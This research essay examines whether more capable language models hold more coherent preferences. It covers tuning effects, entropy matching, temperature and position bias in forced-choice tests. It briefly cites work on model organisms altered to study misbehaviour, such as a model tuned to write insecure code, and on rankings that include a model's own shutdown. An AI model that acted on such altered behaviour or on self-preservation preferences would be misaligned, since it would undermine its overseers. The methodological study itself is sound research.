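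Tuned models also retain some information about the variety missing from their answers. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) reports that tuned models can state how answers should be distributed but don't reproduce that distribution when asked for one answer at a time. For example, a model might correctly say that a population splits 60–40 on an issue but give the majority's answer almost every time. Tuning seems to change which answers a model gives more than which answers it can represent.

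It is less clear which stage is responsible. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) cites Liu's finding that supervised fine-tuning preserves diversity and DPO reduces it. After DPO, for 40–79% of TruthfulQA questions, the model's answers all had the same meaning. TruthfulQA asks about common misconceptions, so some of that agreement could come from answering correctly. *Sample What You Say* (2026), by contrast, cites evidence that the collapse in diversity widens at every stage of post-training.

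### Sharpening, reweighting and relearning

Suppose a pretrained model has a single ranking and chooses the higher-ranked of any two options 60% of the time. Tuning could raise this to 90% without changing the ranking. This sharpening has the same effect on coherence scores as lowering the temperature.

Reweighting requires a model with several rankings. A model trained on text by millions of people might answer from different points of view at different times. For example, it might have three rankings of options A, B and C: ABC (A is best and C is worst), BCA and CAB. If it draws one of these at random for each question, with equal probability, it chooses A over B two times in three, because ABC and CAB both rank A above B. It also chooses B over C and C over A two times in three. The majority choices form a cycle, although every answer comes from a consistent ranking.

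If tuning raises the weight of ABC to 0.8 and lowers the other two to 0.1 each, the model chooses A over B with probability 0.8 + 0.1 = 0.9, B over C with probability 0.9, and A over C with probability 0.8. The majority preferences no longer form a cycle, even though all three rankings are unchanged.

| Weights of ABC, BCA and CAB | A over B | B over C | A over C | Cycles, one answer per pair | Cycles, majority of 20 answers |
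|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | 67% | 67% | 33% | 33% | 82% |
| 0.8, 0.1, 0.1 | 90% | 90% | 80% | 17% | 0.2% |

In this example, the cycle among the majorities disappears as soon as ABC has more than half the weight. A weak preference among raters is enough to change the weights from equal to 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1. ABC is then eight times as likely as each of the other two rankings, which requires a reward gap of β × ln 8 in the formula above. At β = 0.1 the gap is about 0.21, which results if raters prefer answers based on ABC only 55% of the time. This assumes that raters reward all answers based on the same ranking equally, which real raters would not do exactly.

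Relearning means that tuning teaches a ranking the pretrained model did not have in any form, such as CBA in this example. This change best fits the claim that training creates values, though the new ranking would still come from the tuning data.

Sharpening the equal mixture's majorities would make its cycles more frequent, as lowering the temperature did in the earlier example of a 60% cycle. So if a pretrained model's majorities are cyclic and the cycles disappear after tuning, tuning must have done more than sharpen those majorities.

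### Comparing a model before and after tuning

Researchers could tell these changes apart by fitting utilities to a pretrained model and to its tuned version, then calculating the rank correlation between them, which is 1 if both put the outcomes in the same order. The correlation should be close to 1 under sharpening, after allowing for sampling noise, but can be much lower under reweighting. For example, if reweighting changes the main ranking from ABC to BCA, the correlation is −0.5, even though the model has learned nothing new.

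A low correlation therefore leaves both reweighting and relearning possible. The next step would be to split the pretrained model's choices into component rankings, for instance with a mixture model like the one Chawla and colleagues fitted to tuned models, and check whether the tuned model's ranking matches any of them. The test would need many outcomes, because three outcomes have only six possible orders and a match could easily occur by chance. Researchers would also have to fix the components before looking at the tuned model, or they could keep adding components until one matched.

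Pretrained models are hard to test in this way because they often can't do the task. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) always began with supervised fine-tuning in *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* because it teaches a pretrained model to answer with an option number, which their later training stages and evaluation require. *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference* (2026) compared a pretrained 12-billion-parameter model with its tuned version as judges of written work. The pretrained model failed a basic competence check in all three tasks, so the study does not attribute the difference to what tuning taught about preferences. A rise in coherence after tuning could likewise mean only that the model has learned how to answer.

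No published study appears to have made the full comparison. Researchers have scored a pretrained model and its tuned version for coherence, as with GLM-4.5, but the scores alone aren't enough to tell whether the ranking changed. Several studies answer part of the question.

Nutter, Roytburg and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto*, used fitted probabilities to measure decisiveness over 500 outcomes, on a scale from 0 (every pair is at 50–50) to 100 (every choice is certain). The released version of Qwen3-14B scored 65.3. They also trained the pretrained version of the same model on more web text and then tuned it on 200,000 examples, and that version scored 18. Post-training can therefore make a large difference to decisiveness at a fixed model size. But their version was also much less capable, averaging 38 on tests of knowledge, instruction following and tool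 use, compared with 80.7 for the released one, so poorer comprehension might explain much of the gap.

The same study has one comparison that is relevant to reasoning training, which teaches a model to work through a problem before answering. OLMo-3-32B has a chat version and a reasoning version, both developed from the same checkpoint. The chat version scored 61.3 and the reasoning version 33.2. Nutter and colleagues suspect that the chat format distorted another of their tests on the reasoning version, and it may have affected this one too. They don't give a score for the shared checkpoint, so it is unclear whether chat tuning raised decisiveness, reasoning training lowered it, or both.

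Further training can also reduce coherence. When Nutter and colleagues trained Llama-3.3-70B on synthetic documents to give it an unusual trait, its decisiveness fell from 84.8 to 41.6. *your model organisms might be fried*, a LessWrong post, reports similar losses in most models that researchers had altered to study misbehaviour. In *An Investigation of Model Coherence* (2026), GPT-4.1 took the same position all twenty times it was asked to describe itself, but a version trained to write insecure code gave five incompatible accounts. Extra training alone therefore does not explain the rise in coherence.

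In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) followed pretrained models through supervised fine-tuning and then preference tuning. They asked the models 550 questions on 11 contested topics and used GPT-4o to classify each answer as supporting, neutral or opposed. Most of the change came early in supervised fine-tuning, and its direction depended on the data. On immigration, one dataset raised a small Llama model's share of neutral answers by 38 percentage points. Another dataset barely changed that share but raised the share of supporting answers by 15 points.

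Preference tuning on a standard dataset had less effect. On three topics, DPO moved no stance by more than 13 points, and Bhatia and colleagues conclude that preference tuning rarely realigns values. They explain that the chosen and rejected answers in such datasets express nearly the same values. However, another method, SimPO, raised support on climate change by 27 points. Preference data with a deliberate contrast in values could also reshape a model's stances. The results are consistent with supervised fine-tuning mostly setting the direction of a model's stances and ordinary preference tuning mostly sharpening them. This remains an inference, because stances on separate topics are not a ranking.

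Liu and colleagues controlled the data more tightly. They trained three pretrained models on survey questions, with one demographic group's majority answers making up between 0% and 100% of the examples. On reworded versions of these questions, all the models leaned further towards the majority than their training data did. After supervised fine-tuning on different mixtures, versions of one Llama model sided with Democrats anywhere from 0% to 99% of the time on questions where the two parties' majorities disagree. The lean also carried over, more weakly, to questions outside the training data. The tuning data contained no answers to those questions, so the models must have relied partly on links between opinions that they had learned earlier. We would expect this if tuning gives more weight to an existing point of view, although the models could also have generalised from similar questions.

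When the models reasoned before answering, the amplification largely disappeared and their answers stayed close to the mixture in the training data. This result and the lower score of OLMo's reasoning version give some reason to doubt that more reasoning automatically makes choices more one-sided.

Hung (2026), in *How much of a measured AI preference is the model*, compared eight models' rankings of 15 outcomes, including shutdown and loss of memory, across five question formats. Two of the models, Llama 3.1-70B and Hermes 3, share a pretrained model, so any real difference between their rankings must come from post-training. But each model's ranking varied greatly with the question format, and Hung estimates that measuring a ranking with a reliability of 0.80, where 1 is perfect, would take about 38 formats. Unreliable measurement lowers the correlation between two rankings even if the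 models agree, so a comparison before and after tuning would need many formats too. Neither model in Hung's pair is the pretrained model itself, so comparing them also can't separate reweighting from relearning.

This matters for the trend with capability because Mazeika and colleagues tested only chat models, and tuning may have affected the larger ones more. Asvin G. and Lindsey found that tuned models are more certain when continuing their own text than when continuing another model's. This difference was largest in models with about 70 billion parameters and absent in those with about 2 billion. It was also absent in the pretrained 70-billion-parameter model they tested. A forced choice contains almost no text written by the model, so this effect may contribute little there. Still, it shows that tuning can reduce entropy more in larger models, which would produce a trend with size even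 if pretrained models had none.

### Is a collapse onto one ranking a gain in coherence?

Even if the trend turned out to be mostly reweighting, one could still call it a real gain, because coherence concerns how choices fit together, not where they came from. A person torn between three careers who settles on one has become more coherent, even if none of the three was new to them.

The gain also matters in practice, because it makes the model harder to exploit whether tuning created an ordering or only removed variety. A trader could offer the model from the ABC example three swaps, each for a small fee: B for its C, then A for its B, then C for its A. At equal weights, the model accepts all three 30% of the time and ends up with what it started with, minus the fees. At weights of 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1, this falls to 16%.

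Sceptics can accept this and still reject the conclusion that values emerge as models become more capable. If the pretrained model already contained several rankings, tuning selected one of them, and different tuning data might have selected another. The result would then be better evidence about the developer's choices than about the effects of capability.

The rejected rankings may also return when the context changes. *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (2026) found that a model's deployment setting changes how it ranks countries by preference. Asvin G. and Lindsey found that entropy also varies with role and was lowest when the model wrote as its default assistant character. A coherence score measured in that role may describe only that role, while other roles have their own rankings.

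People also choose differently as parents and as employees, so some dependence on role is compatible with having values. The stability checks by Mazeika and colleagues varied the language, wording and surrounding text, but not the persona, so they don't show whether a common order remains across roles. An order that held across personas would be much harder to dismiss as the product of a narrow tuning context. If each persona had its own order, the default assistant could still get a high score, because the model could contain many rankings and usually show only one.

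## How can models be compared at equal randomness?

Entropy matching means adjusting models, or their scores, to the same level of randomness before comparing how coherent their choices look. We can do this without knowing why capable models answer less randomly.

Models set to the same temperature can still differ in how much their answers vary, so matching temperature is not enough. Huang, Diggans and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating LLM-Generated Preference Distributions*, asked models for the probability that a traveller from Indianapolis would choose each of 300 airports. At a temperature of 0.2, the answers of a Llama model with 8 billion parameters varied far more than those of two larger versions. The smallest model listed 29 different destinations in its first answer and 100 across twenty answers, while the version with 70 billion parameters went from 19 to 32 and the one with 405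 billion from 30 to 54.

### Matching step by step

The researchers first fix a list of pairs and use it for every model. For example, 60 outcomes give 1,770 pairs, few enough to ask about all of them. They also decide in advance which pairs to hold out when fitting utilities.

The next step is to put each pair to each model in both orders and record the log-odds of the two answers. The log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds of one answer over the other, so even odds give 0 and odds of 3 to 1 give about 1.1. When the answer is a single letter, the log-odds equal the difference between the two letters' scores, so one run of the model per prompt gives the exact figure. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* reports such measurements for seven open-weight models on the same pairs of portfolios.

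The third step is to choose a temperature for each model. Temperature divides the log-odds, so the mean entropy over all prompts rises steadily with temperature. A computer can therefore search for the temperature that gives a chosen entropy. Suppose one model has log-odds of 2 on every pair, which gives an entropy of 0.53 bits, and another has log-odds of 0.5, which gives 0.96 bits. Running the first model at a temperature of 4 raises its entropy to match the second model's.

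Finally, the researchers draw the same number of answers from each model, say ten per order, and recompute the cycle rate and the held-out fit. They can simulate the draws from the probabilities they already have. This takes almost no compute, so they can repeat it many times to average out random variation, and try several entropy targets.

### Reading the results

Three imaginary models compare three options in pairs. The large model and the first small model have the same ranking, but the large model's log-odds are five times as big. The second small model has no ranking. It chooses option 1 over 2, 2 over 3 and 3 over 1, each 60% of the time. The table shows the cycle rates we calculated for one answer per pair.

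| Model | All at temperature 1 | All at 0.94 bits | All at 0.39 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large, with a ranking | 2.7% | 22% | 2.7% |
| Small, with the same ranking | 22% | 22% | 2.7% |
| Small, without a ranking | 28% | 31% | 79% |

At temperature 1, both small models look much less coherent than the large one and similar to each other. At matched randomness, the first small model is identical to the large one. The second is only a little worse than the large model at the high target but very different from it at the low target.

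If real models behaved like the first small model, the trend with capability would flatten at every entropy target, and differences in randomness would be enough to explain the original trend. If less capable models still had more cycles at equal entropy, especially at low targets, capable models would have more orderly choices as well as less random ones. If the trend shrank without disappearing, both explanations would be partly right. If it reversed, capable models would produce more cycles than less capable ones at equal entropy, so their low cycle rates would come entirely from answering more predictably.

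Low randomness targets separate the models best because noise pushes every model's cycle rate towards 25%. But they also give full weight to close calls, where incidental wording may decide the answer. Reporting a curve over several targets would therefore be better than reporting a single matched figure.

Two models with equal mean entropy can still be random in different ways. A model that splits every pair 89–11 has a mean entropy of 0.5 bits, and so does one that always makes the same choice on half of the pairs and splits the rest 50–50. With twenty answers per pair, the first has an accuracy ceiling of nearly 100% and the second only 75%. The researchers should also either check that the models' choice probabilities have similar distributions or correct for the accuracy ceiling.

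### Corrections without new samples

Some corrections adjust the score without changing the model. The simplest is to divide held-out accuracy by its ceiling, the highest accuracy possible given the model's randomness.

Jee and Shaw (2026), in *Critical Acclaim Orientation in Large Language Models*, had eight models from four developers choose between films from a list of 200. Fitted utilities predicted between 68.9% and 83.0% of held-out comparisons, which was 82–90% of the maximum that each model's consistency allowed. Inconsistency between repeated answers therefore accounted for part of the apparent poor fit.

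This ratio gives a perfect score to a model that chooses by coin toss, because its accuracy and its ceiling are both 50%. Subtracting chance from both numbers helps, and can lower the score considerably. If the lowest accuracy and the lowest ratio in Jee and Shaw's study belong to the same model, its ceiling is about 84%. The utilities then recover 19 of the 34 percentage points available above chance, or 56%, compared with 82% before the correction. For a pure coin-tosser, the corrected ratio is zero divided by zero. It is appropriate that this is undefined, since there is nothing for a ranking to explain.

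Jee and Shaw also compared each model's cycle rate with one simulated from its fitted Bradley–Terry utilities. The simulated rates were 16.1–19.9%, while the real ones were 3.8–12.7%. They conclude that the models are more coherent than the Bradley–Terry model assumes. But some of the gap may arise because they ran the models at temperature 0, where answers rarely change, while the simulation draws a fresh answer for every comparison.

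Another correction uses probabilities rather than right and wrong predictions. Let p be the probability that the model chooses the first option of a pair, and q the probability that the fitted utilities predict. The cross-entropy,

−p log₂ q − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − q),

measures how badly q predicts the model's answers. Even a perfect prediction, q = p, leaves a cross-entropy equal to the entropy of the choices themselves. Subtracting that entropy gives the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

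D = p log₂ (p/q) + (1 − p) log₂ ((1 − p)/(1 − q)),

which is zero when the prediction is exactly right and positive otherwise.

For example, suppose a small model splits a pair 60–40 and the fitted utilities predict exactly that. The cross-entropy is 0.97 bits, all of it due to randomness, and the divergence is zero. A large model splits the pair 90–10, but its utilities predict 70–30. Its cross-entropy is only 0.64 bits because its answers are easier to predict, yet its divergence is 0.17 bits. The utilities therefore fit the large model better by cross-entropy but worse by divergence.

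The divergence is also biased, in favour of random models. In the three-option cycle where each choice splits 60–40, the best single ranking predicts 50–50 for every pair, which leaves a divergence of 0.03 bits. At a fifth of the temperature, the divergence rises to 0.48 bits, although the model still favours the same option in each pair. We can correct for this by dividing the ranking's divergence by the divergence from 50–50, which equals 1 minus the entropy, and subtracting the result from 1. This gives the share of the model's departure from 50–50 that the ranking explains, which is 0 for the cycle at either temperature and 1 for a perfect fit.

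These corrections work best with exact log-odds. If researchers estimate p from twenty samples, sampling error adds about 0.04 bits to the divergence for a fairly even pair, which is more than the misfit of the 60–40 cycle.

### Position bias changes with temperature

Lowering the temperature can make a model's choices less decisive when they are averaged over both option orders, even as its answer to each prompt becomes more certain. Suppose that at temperature 1 the log-odds of choosing the kayak are +4 when it comes first and −1 when it comes second. The model then chooses it 98% of the time in the first order and 27% in the second, an average of 63%. As the temperature approaches 0, these become 100% and 0%, and the average approaches 50%. The average is also close to 50% at very high temperatures, where each choice is nearly random.

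We get a different result if we average the log-odds instead of the probabilities. The average of +4 and −1 is +1.5, a mild preference for the kayak, and the remaining 2.5 in each order is position bias. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* uses this correction. The corrected log-odds never change sign with temperature, so it seems sensible to use them for both the matching and the simulated draws. However, the result no longer describes how the model would answer, and the correction assumes that being listed first shifts either option's log-odds by the same amount.

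The choice matters because position bias can be very large. When *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* offered models two identical portfolios, Llama-3.1-8B split its probability about 58–42 between the two answer letters on average, while Qwen3-14B gave one letter more than 99.9%. Under ordinary order averaging, a model like Qwen3-14B would produce many ties, even when it prefers one of the options.

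Mazeika and colleagues found that when GPT-4o chooses between a car and money, it takes the car if the alternative is $1,000 and the money if it is $10,000, regardless of which option is listed first. At $3,000, it answers "A" in both orders, which they take as a sign of indifference. But a preference weaker than the position bias would produce the same answers, and we could tell the two apart only from the log-odds.

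Position bias may also explain the low ceilings in Jee and Shaw's study. When they repeated a comparison ten times, every model gave its majority answer at least 95.9% of the time on average. Yet the ceiling for the model with the lowest accuracy is at most about 84%. In the main experiment they randomised the order of the films, so a model with a fixed answer to each prompt could still appear inconsistent. Their method also favoured close pairs, where the answers are less stable.

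### Hidden probabilities

Researchers can't read log-odds directly from many closed models, so they have to estimate them from repeated answers. This works poorly for strong preferences. If a model gives the same answer twenty times out of twenty, its log-odds could be 10 or 3, since log-odds of 3 would produce such a streak 38% of the time. We can't calculate how the model would behave at another temperature without knowing its log-odds more precisely.

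Sampling at a higher temperature would help equalize randomness, but some developers don't allow it. According to *Preference Reasoning under Indeterminacy in Large Language Models*, GPT-5.2 and Gemini-2.5-Pro have no temperature control and run at a fixed default. The only ways to match such a model are to adjust the others to its level or to replace some of its answers with coin tosses. Coin tosses affect all pairs equally, whereas a higher temperature mostly affects pairs between which the model has only a weak preference.

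Models that reason before answering pose a further problem, because the final letter may be almost certain once the reasoning has reached a conclusion, with most of the randomness in which conclusion it reaches. Changing the temperature only for the final letter would then have little effect. The models in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* all answer without reasoning, which avoids this problem but leaves out many current systems.

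Even open models put some probability on text other than "A" or "B", and for Llama-3.1-70B the share was about a quarter. Calculating from the log-odds of the two letters excludes this probability, whereas ordinary sampling would produce more answers that are neither letter as the temperature rose.

### Different pairs for different models

In the original tests, Mazeika and colleagues used each model's own fitted utilities to pick out close calls, so the models weren't all tested on the same pairs. This method finds pairs that really are close if the model has a clear ranking, but a very noisy model's fitted utilities are unreliable, so its selected pairs are more like a random sample. The more coherent model may therefore get a harder test, which would make the trend look weaker than it is. We can't be sure of the size of this effect, or even its direction, without asking all models about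 the same pairs.

Jee and Shaw selected pairs in a similar way and then concentrated on films near the top of each model's ranking. They repeated the procedure five times per model, and the rankings correlated at 0.83 to 0.93 on average. This agreement suggests that the selection doesn't distort a model's own ranking much, but it doesn't make the cycle rates of two models comparable.

### Matching away a real preference

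Suppose a large model almost always prefers a fall in global poverty to a kayak, while a small one does so only 70% of the time. Raising the large model's temperature until it also prefers the fall in poverty 70% of the time removes this difference, but the difference could be what someone means by having values. Low entropy would then be a mediator, and a flat trend after matching entropy would not show that the values were illusory.

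One partial remedy would be to set each model's temperature so that all the models answer a separate set of questions with equal randomness, and then use those temperatures for the preference questions. This would remove differences in how random the models' answers are in general but keep differences in the strength of their preferences. It would work only if randomness on the separate questions reflected that general tendency and little else, and capable models may answer those questions less randomly simply because they know the answers.

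### What researchers have tested

No published study appears to have compared the preference coherence of different models at matched entropy. Several studies have varied the temperature or removed its effect, but for other purposes.

The most direct test is the temperature check by Mazeika and colleagues, in which the mean utilities of GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini correlated above 0.99 across temperatures. But a correlation doesn't change if all the utilities move twice as far apart, so this check could not have detected a change in sharpness. They also didn't report the cycle rate or the held-out fit at each temperature, so the check is weak evidence on whether randomness explains the trend.

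*The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* comes closer, because it scores transitivity by asking only which portfolio has the higher corrected log-odds. Temperature drops out, which amounts to matching all the open models at zero entropy. The models differ enormously in sharpness. The same difference in utility moves the log-odds of Gemma-4-31B about 38 times as far as those of Llama-3.1-8B, so Gemma would need a temperature 38 times as high to be equally random. Yet Llama's choices were transitive in 99.4% of the triples scored and Gemma's in 96.8%. (A coin-tosser would get 50% here, because the score covers only triples whose first two choices form a chain.)

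Sharper models were not more coherent in this setting. But the test was easy. Each portfolio had only two numbers, an expected return and a measure of risk, and all the open models scored above 95%. Choices among hundreds of unrelated outcomes leave much more room for preference cycles. Claude 4.5 Haiku, a closed model, had the lowest score, 85.7%, which may partly reflect error in estimating its probabilities.

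Huang and colleagues varied the temperature from 0.1 to 1.0 for models that stated their preferences as probabilities. As the temperature rose, the stated distributions became more spread out, and the overlap between the five most likely options in different answers fell from 0.93 at a temperature of 0.2 to 0.81 at 1.0. At temperature 0, the main 70-billion-parameter model still listed 27 destinations for travellers from Indianapolis, compared with 32 at 0.2. A model can thus state a wide spread of preferences even when its output doesn't vary, so matching models on the randomness of their output wouldn't equalise the spreads they state. Huang and colleagues tested nine open-weight models but didn't compute cycles or fit utilities. They left out closed models because processing by the providers could distort the distributions.

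Matching models on entropy makes no sense for some definitions of coherence. *An Investigation of Model Coherence* treats a model as incoherent if it contradicts itself when asked the same question again. Its researchers asked each model 175 questions, twenty times each, had another model sort the answers into mutually incompatible positions, and calculated the entropy over those positions. The 16 standard models from OpenAI and Anthropic averaged 0.06 nats (a nat is about 1.44 bits), equivalent to about 1.06 positions per question, and the narrowly fine-tuned models scored 0.10 to 0.85 nats higher. Because this entropy is the coherence score, matching the models on it would give them all the same score.

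The researchers justify using entropy by choosing questions where neither ambiguity nor indifference should excuse a contradiction, such as whether it is fine to drive after four beers. But in forced choices, such as between a kayak and a horse, some of the entropy may come from harmless indifference. The paper cites a 2025 finding by Khan and others that GPT-4o chose a neutral option in every comparison once they offered one. It seems reasonable to adjust for entropy that comes from indifference, but not for entropy that comes from contradictory advice about drink-driving.

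The same study also warns about adjusted scores in general. Hägele and others (2026) reported that models become less coherent as they grow, using a score that divides the random part of a model's error by its total error. For multiple-choice questions, this is roughly the share of answers that differ from the model's most common answer, divided by the share that are wrong. The score can rise simply because a model makes fewer mistakes. A model that answers correctly eight times out of nine gets 1, the worst possible score, while one that gives the same wrong answer eight times and the correct answer once gets 0.125.

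In a reanalysis of the data, four simpler measures, including the entropy of the answers, all fell from the smallest to the largest model in the Qwen3, Gemma 3 and Llama 3 families. The questions were the hardest fifth of MMLU, and each has a correct answer, so larger models become less random even when the task tests knowledge rather than preference.

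## Are capable models more coherent because they handle the question better?

Larger models answer both exam questions and preference questions less randomly, so part of the improvement may be a general skill with questions of this form. To show a preference in a forced choice, a model has to read both options, track which letter stands for which, reply with a letter, and disregard the order of the options.

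Mixing up the answer letters can make a model's preferences look weaker than they are. If a model prefers the kayak to the horse 90% of the time but mixes up the letters on a fifth of its answers, it will give the kayak's letter only 74% of the time.

*The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* measures two of these skills separately from transitivity. It scores format-following by how much probability a model gives to the permitted letters, and position handling by whether the model gives two identical options equal probability. Position handling was one of the two weakest scores across the twelve models, yet their rankings of portfolios were almost perfectly consistent after a correction for position. A model can therefore handle the question badly and still have a consistent ranking.

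### Position bias and model size

Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models*, ran MMLU four times on each of eight models. The correct answer was always A in the first run, always B in the second, and so on. A model unaffected by position would get the same score each time. The table shows the difference between each model's best and worst runs, in percentage points.

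| Model | Letter only | Letter only, after five example questions | Step-by-step reasoning first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 15.3 | 56.9 | 5.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | 6.6 | 6.2 | 5.0 |
| Qwen3-30B | 8.6 | 19.8 | 3.4 |
| Qwen3-32B | 7.8 | 3.4 | 2.9 |
| Qwen3-235B | 12.1 | 10.1 | 2.7 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 1.6 | 10.1 | 3.4 |
| DeepSeek-V4 | 8.1 | 7.2 | 1.5 |
| GPT-5.2 | 3.6 | 2.2 | 3.6 |

Li and colleagues conclude that larger models have much less position bias. The smallest model clearly has more, but in the first column, which is closest to the letter-only format of Mazeika and colleagues, bias does not decline steadily above 8 billion parameters. Reasoning before answering helps most models. Ajayi and colleagues use the preference prompt both with and without reasoning, so the two versions can be compared on the same questions.

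A smaller difference between runs doesn't necessarily mean a weaker habit. A model that is sure of an answer will give it wherever it appears, so the same habit changes fewer answers when a model knows more.

The smallest model Mazeika and colleagues tested has only 0.5 billion parameters, so poor handling of the question may account for many of the cycles in their smallest models. It explains the differences among their larger models less convincingly.

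The order of the options can matter more when there is no right answer. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026) re-examines experiments in which models chose between two texts. Across 27 runs, order alone decided 8% to 84% of the choices, with a median of 40%. Llama 3.1 70B chose the first text 92% of the time in one run, while GPT-3.5 chose it 11% of the time in another. When GPT-3.5 repeated that comparison on the same day, it chose the first text 49% of the time, so one model's position bias can vary between runs.

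Averages can hide answers that change with the order of the options. *Off-Target Effects of Response-Style Alignment in a Korean 27B Language Model* (2026) tested a model on questions about social bias that included an "unknown" option. Using a single fixed order misstated the overall rate of "unknown" answers by only 0.21 percentage points, but the model switched between "unknown" and a definite answer on 7.8% of the questions when the options moved. Cycles depend on individual pairs, so they can reveal switches that cancel out in an average.

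Some evidence also suggests that larger models have more position bias, but it comes from a different task. In *Do Large Language Models Plan Answer Positions?* (2026), models wrote multiple-choice questions, and some of the larger ones distributed the correct answers less evenly over the letters.

### Does always answering "A" express indifference?

Mazeika and colleagues describe the habit of giving the same letter in both orders of the options as a learned strategy for expressing indifference. If they are right, the habit is compatible with coherent preferences and is little evidence about skill.

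The paper's evidence is that averaging over both orders improves the held-out fit, and that GPT-4o's order effect depends on the amount when it chooses between a car and money. At $3,000 it answers "A" in both orders, but at $1,000 and $10,000 it picks the same option whichever order they appear in.

Averaging out a meaningless bias would also improve the fit, as would averaging out a bias that comes from not understanding the options. Let d be the log-odds in favour of the car that come from the content of the options, and α the extra log-odds for whichever option is labelled A. The log-odds of choosing the car are then d + α when the car is option A and d − α when it is option B. If α is positive, the model favours "A" in both orders whenever d lies between −α and α.

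This can happen because the model is indifferent, so d is zero, or because its preference is weaker than the habit. It can also happen because the model hasn't understood the options, so their content contributes nothing and d is again zero. Averaging over both orders removes the letter's advantage, so it should improve the fit in all three cases.

GPT-4o probably understood the question in the car example, because its other two answers follow the content of the options. But GPT-4o is a capable model, and weaker models show order effects more often. A simple check is to have a model choose between two outcomes from Mazeika and colleagues' list, receiving $10 and receiving $500,000. A model that answers "A" in both orders is probably not indifferent between them.

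Uncertainty can produce the same behaviour on exam questions. *Off-Target Effects of Response-Style Alignment in a Korean 27B Language Model* cites Pezeshkpour and Hruschka, who found that reordering the options changed multiple-choice results by roughly 13% to 85%. They attribute this to position bias when a model is uncertain between its top choices. These questions have correct answers, so a model that falls back on position presumably doesn't know which answer is right.

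Li and colleagues also tested models on translated MMLU questions, with step-by-step reasoning. For Qwen3-32B, the difference between the best and worst runs was 2.9 points in English and 29.5 in Arabic. For Qwen3-30B, it was 3.4 points in English and 27.5 in Japanese. The simplest explanation is that these models understood less in Arabic and Japanese and relied more on position. Comprehension may not explain everything, however, because the difference for GPT-5.2 was 3.6 points in English and 20.8 in Chinese.

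The habit may also have a simpler cause than strategy. Zheng and others traced the preference for certain option letters to token bias, a general tendency to output some pieces of text more than others. *One Bias After Another* (2026) found position bias in reward models too, with deviations of 2% to 28% across answer positions. Preference tuning with such a reward model could teach a language model to favour a letter even if choosing that letter expresses nothing.

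If a model picks a letter to express indifference, we might expect it to do so mostly when two options are close in utility. A fixed bias toward that letter would produce the same pattern, because it can only reverse choices between close options. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* reports that presentation changes the strength of models' preferences, but that this changes their choices only when they are nearly indifferent.

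Varying the price of the car in small steps would be a better test. Suppose GPT-4o is indifferent between the car and $3,000, and prefers $4,000 to $3,000. To be consistent, it should prefer $4,000 to the car. If it still answered "A" in both orders at $4,000, and again at $5,000, these answers could not all express indifference in the decision-theoretic sense. Mazeika and colleagues give results for only three prices, so we don't know how wide the range of prices is over which GPT-4o answers "A" in both orders.

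Researchers could also offer a neutral answer. *Mind the Gap* (2026) adds "Equal" and "Depends" to a set of moral dilemmas that otherwise require a choice between two actions. If a model answers "A" in both orders because it is indifferent, it should tend to answer "Equal" to the same pairs when that option is offered.

This test would be uninformative for GPT-4o, which Khan and others found always took the neutral option. The position of the neutral option can also affect the results. The Korean model answered "unknown" 92.6% of the time when that option came first and more than 95% of the time when it came second or third, so researchers would need to rotate the neutral option too. They could also replace the letters with random identifiers, as Chawla and colleagues do, to separate a tendency to answer "A" from a tendency to choose the first option.

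### A lettered exam as the measure of capability

Mazeika and colleagues' measure of capability, MMLU, is also a lettered test, so trouble with letters can lower both scores at once.

Suppose two models have the same knowledge and rank outcomes the same way. Both would score 80% on MMLU if they always matched the answer options to their letters correctly, but the second fails to match them on 40% of questions and answers "A" on those. If "A" is correct on a quarter of those questions, the second model scores 0.6 × 80% + 0.4 × 25% = 58%.

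In the preference test, the second model gives the same letter in both orders on 40% of pairs, and order averaging turns these into ties. If a coin toss breaks each tie, about 16% of the second model's triples are cycles, while the first model has none. Collecting more answers per pair would not fix this, because the model makes the same mistake each time. A graph of these two models would show coherence rising with capability, although they differ only in how well they handle letters.

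### The trend with other measures of capability

Wang and colleagues used the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index instead of MMLU, and their 20 models, from ten providers, score between 12 and 57 on it. In each trial, the model wrote "A" or "B" on the first line and then started the chosen task. A model that writes "A" and then performs task B has probably mixed up the letters, so counting these mismatches would give a direct measure of letter handling.

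In the first of three experiments, models chose between a shorter and a longer version of the same task, which was either tedious, such as sorting words alphabetically, or creative, such as writing metaphors. In the second, they chose which of two questions to answer. The questions came from a set of 180 real Quora questions and 20 synthetic "leisure" questions, which the researchers designed to elicit the kind of text that models produce when they can write about anything. The third experiment used work tasks from GDPval, an OpenAI dataset covering 44 occupations. The researchers cut off the answers to these tasks at 300 tokens, but the models didn't know this when they chose.

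More capable models tended to have fewer cycles (r = −0.67) and to be more decisive (r = 0.51) on the Quora-style questions. Decisiveness, which Wang and colleagues call preference strength, also rose with capability on the work tasks (r = 0.55).

Wang and colleagues remove position bias before they calculate strength but not before they count cycles. They report the bias in Elo points. A bias of 200 points means that a model choosing between two equally preferred options picks the favoured position 76% of the time. Models that always reason or can choose to do so had an average bias of 94 points on the questions and 101 on the work tasks, compared with 230 and 417 for models without reasoning. Wang and colleagues suggest that reasoning helps a model consider both options, and that longer task descriptions make position bias worse.

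Bias of this size can produce many cycles. In the earlier three-option example, a model that chose the better of two neighbours 88% of the time had cycles in 2.7% of triples. Llama 3.3 70B had a bias of 483 points on the Quora-style questions. If the model in the example had the same bias and answered once per pair, with the order chosen at random, its cycle rate would rise to about 15%. With the 964-point bias that Llama 3.3 70B had on the work tasks, the rate would rise to about 25%, the same as for coin tosses.

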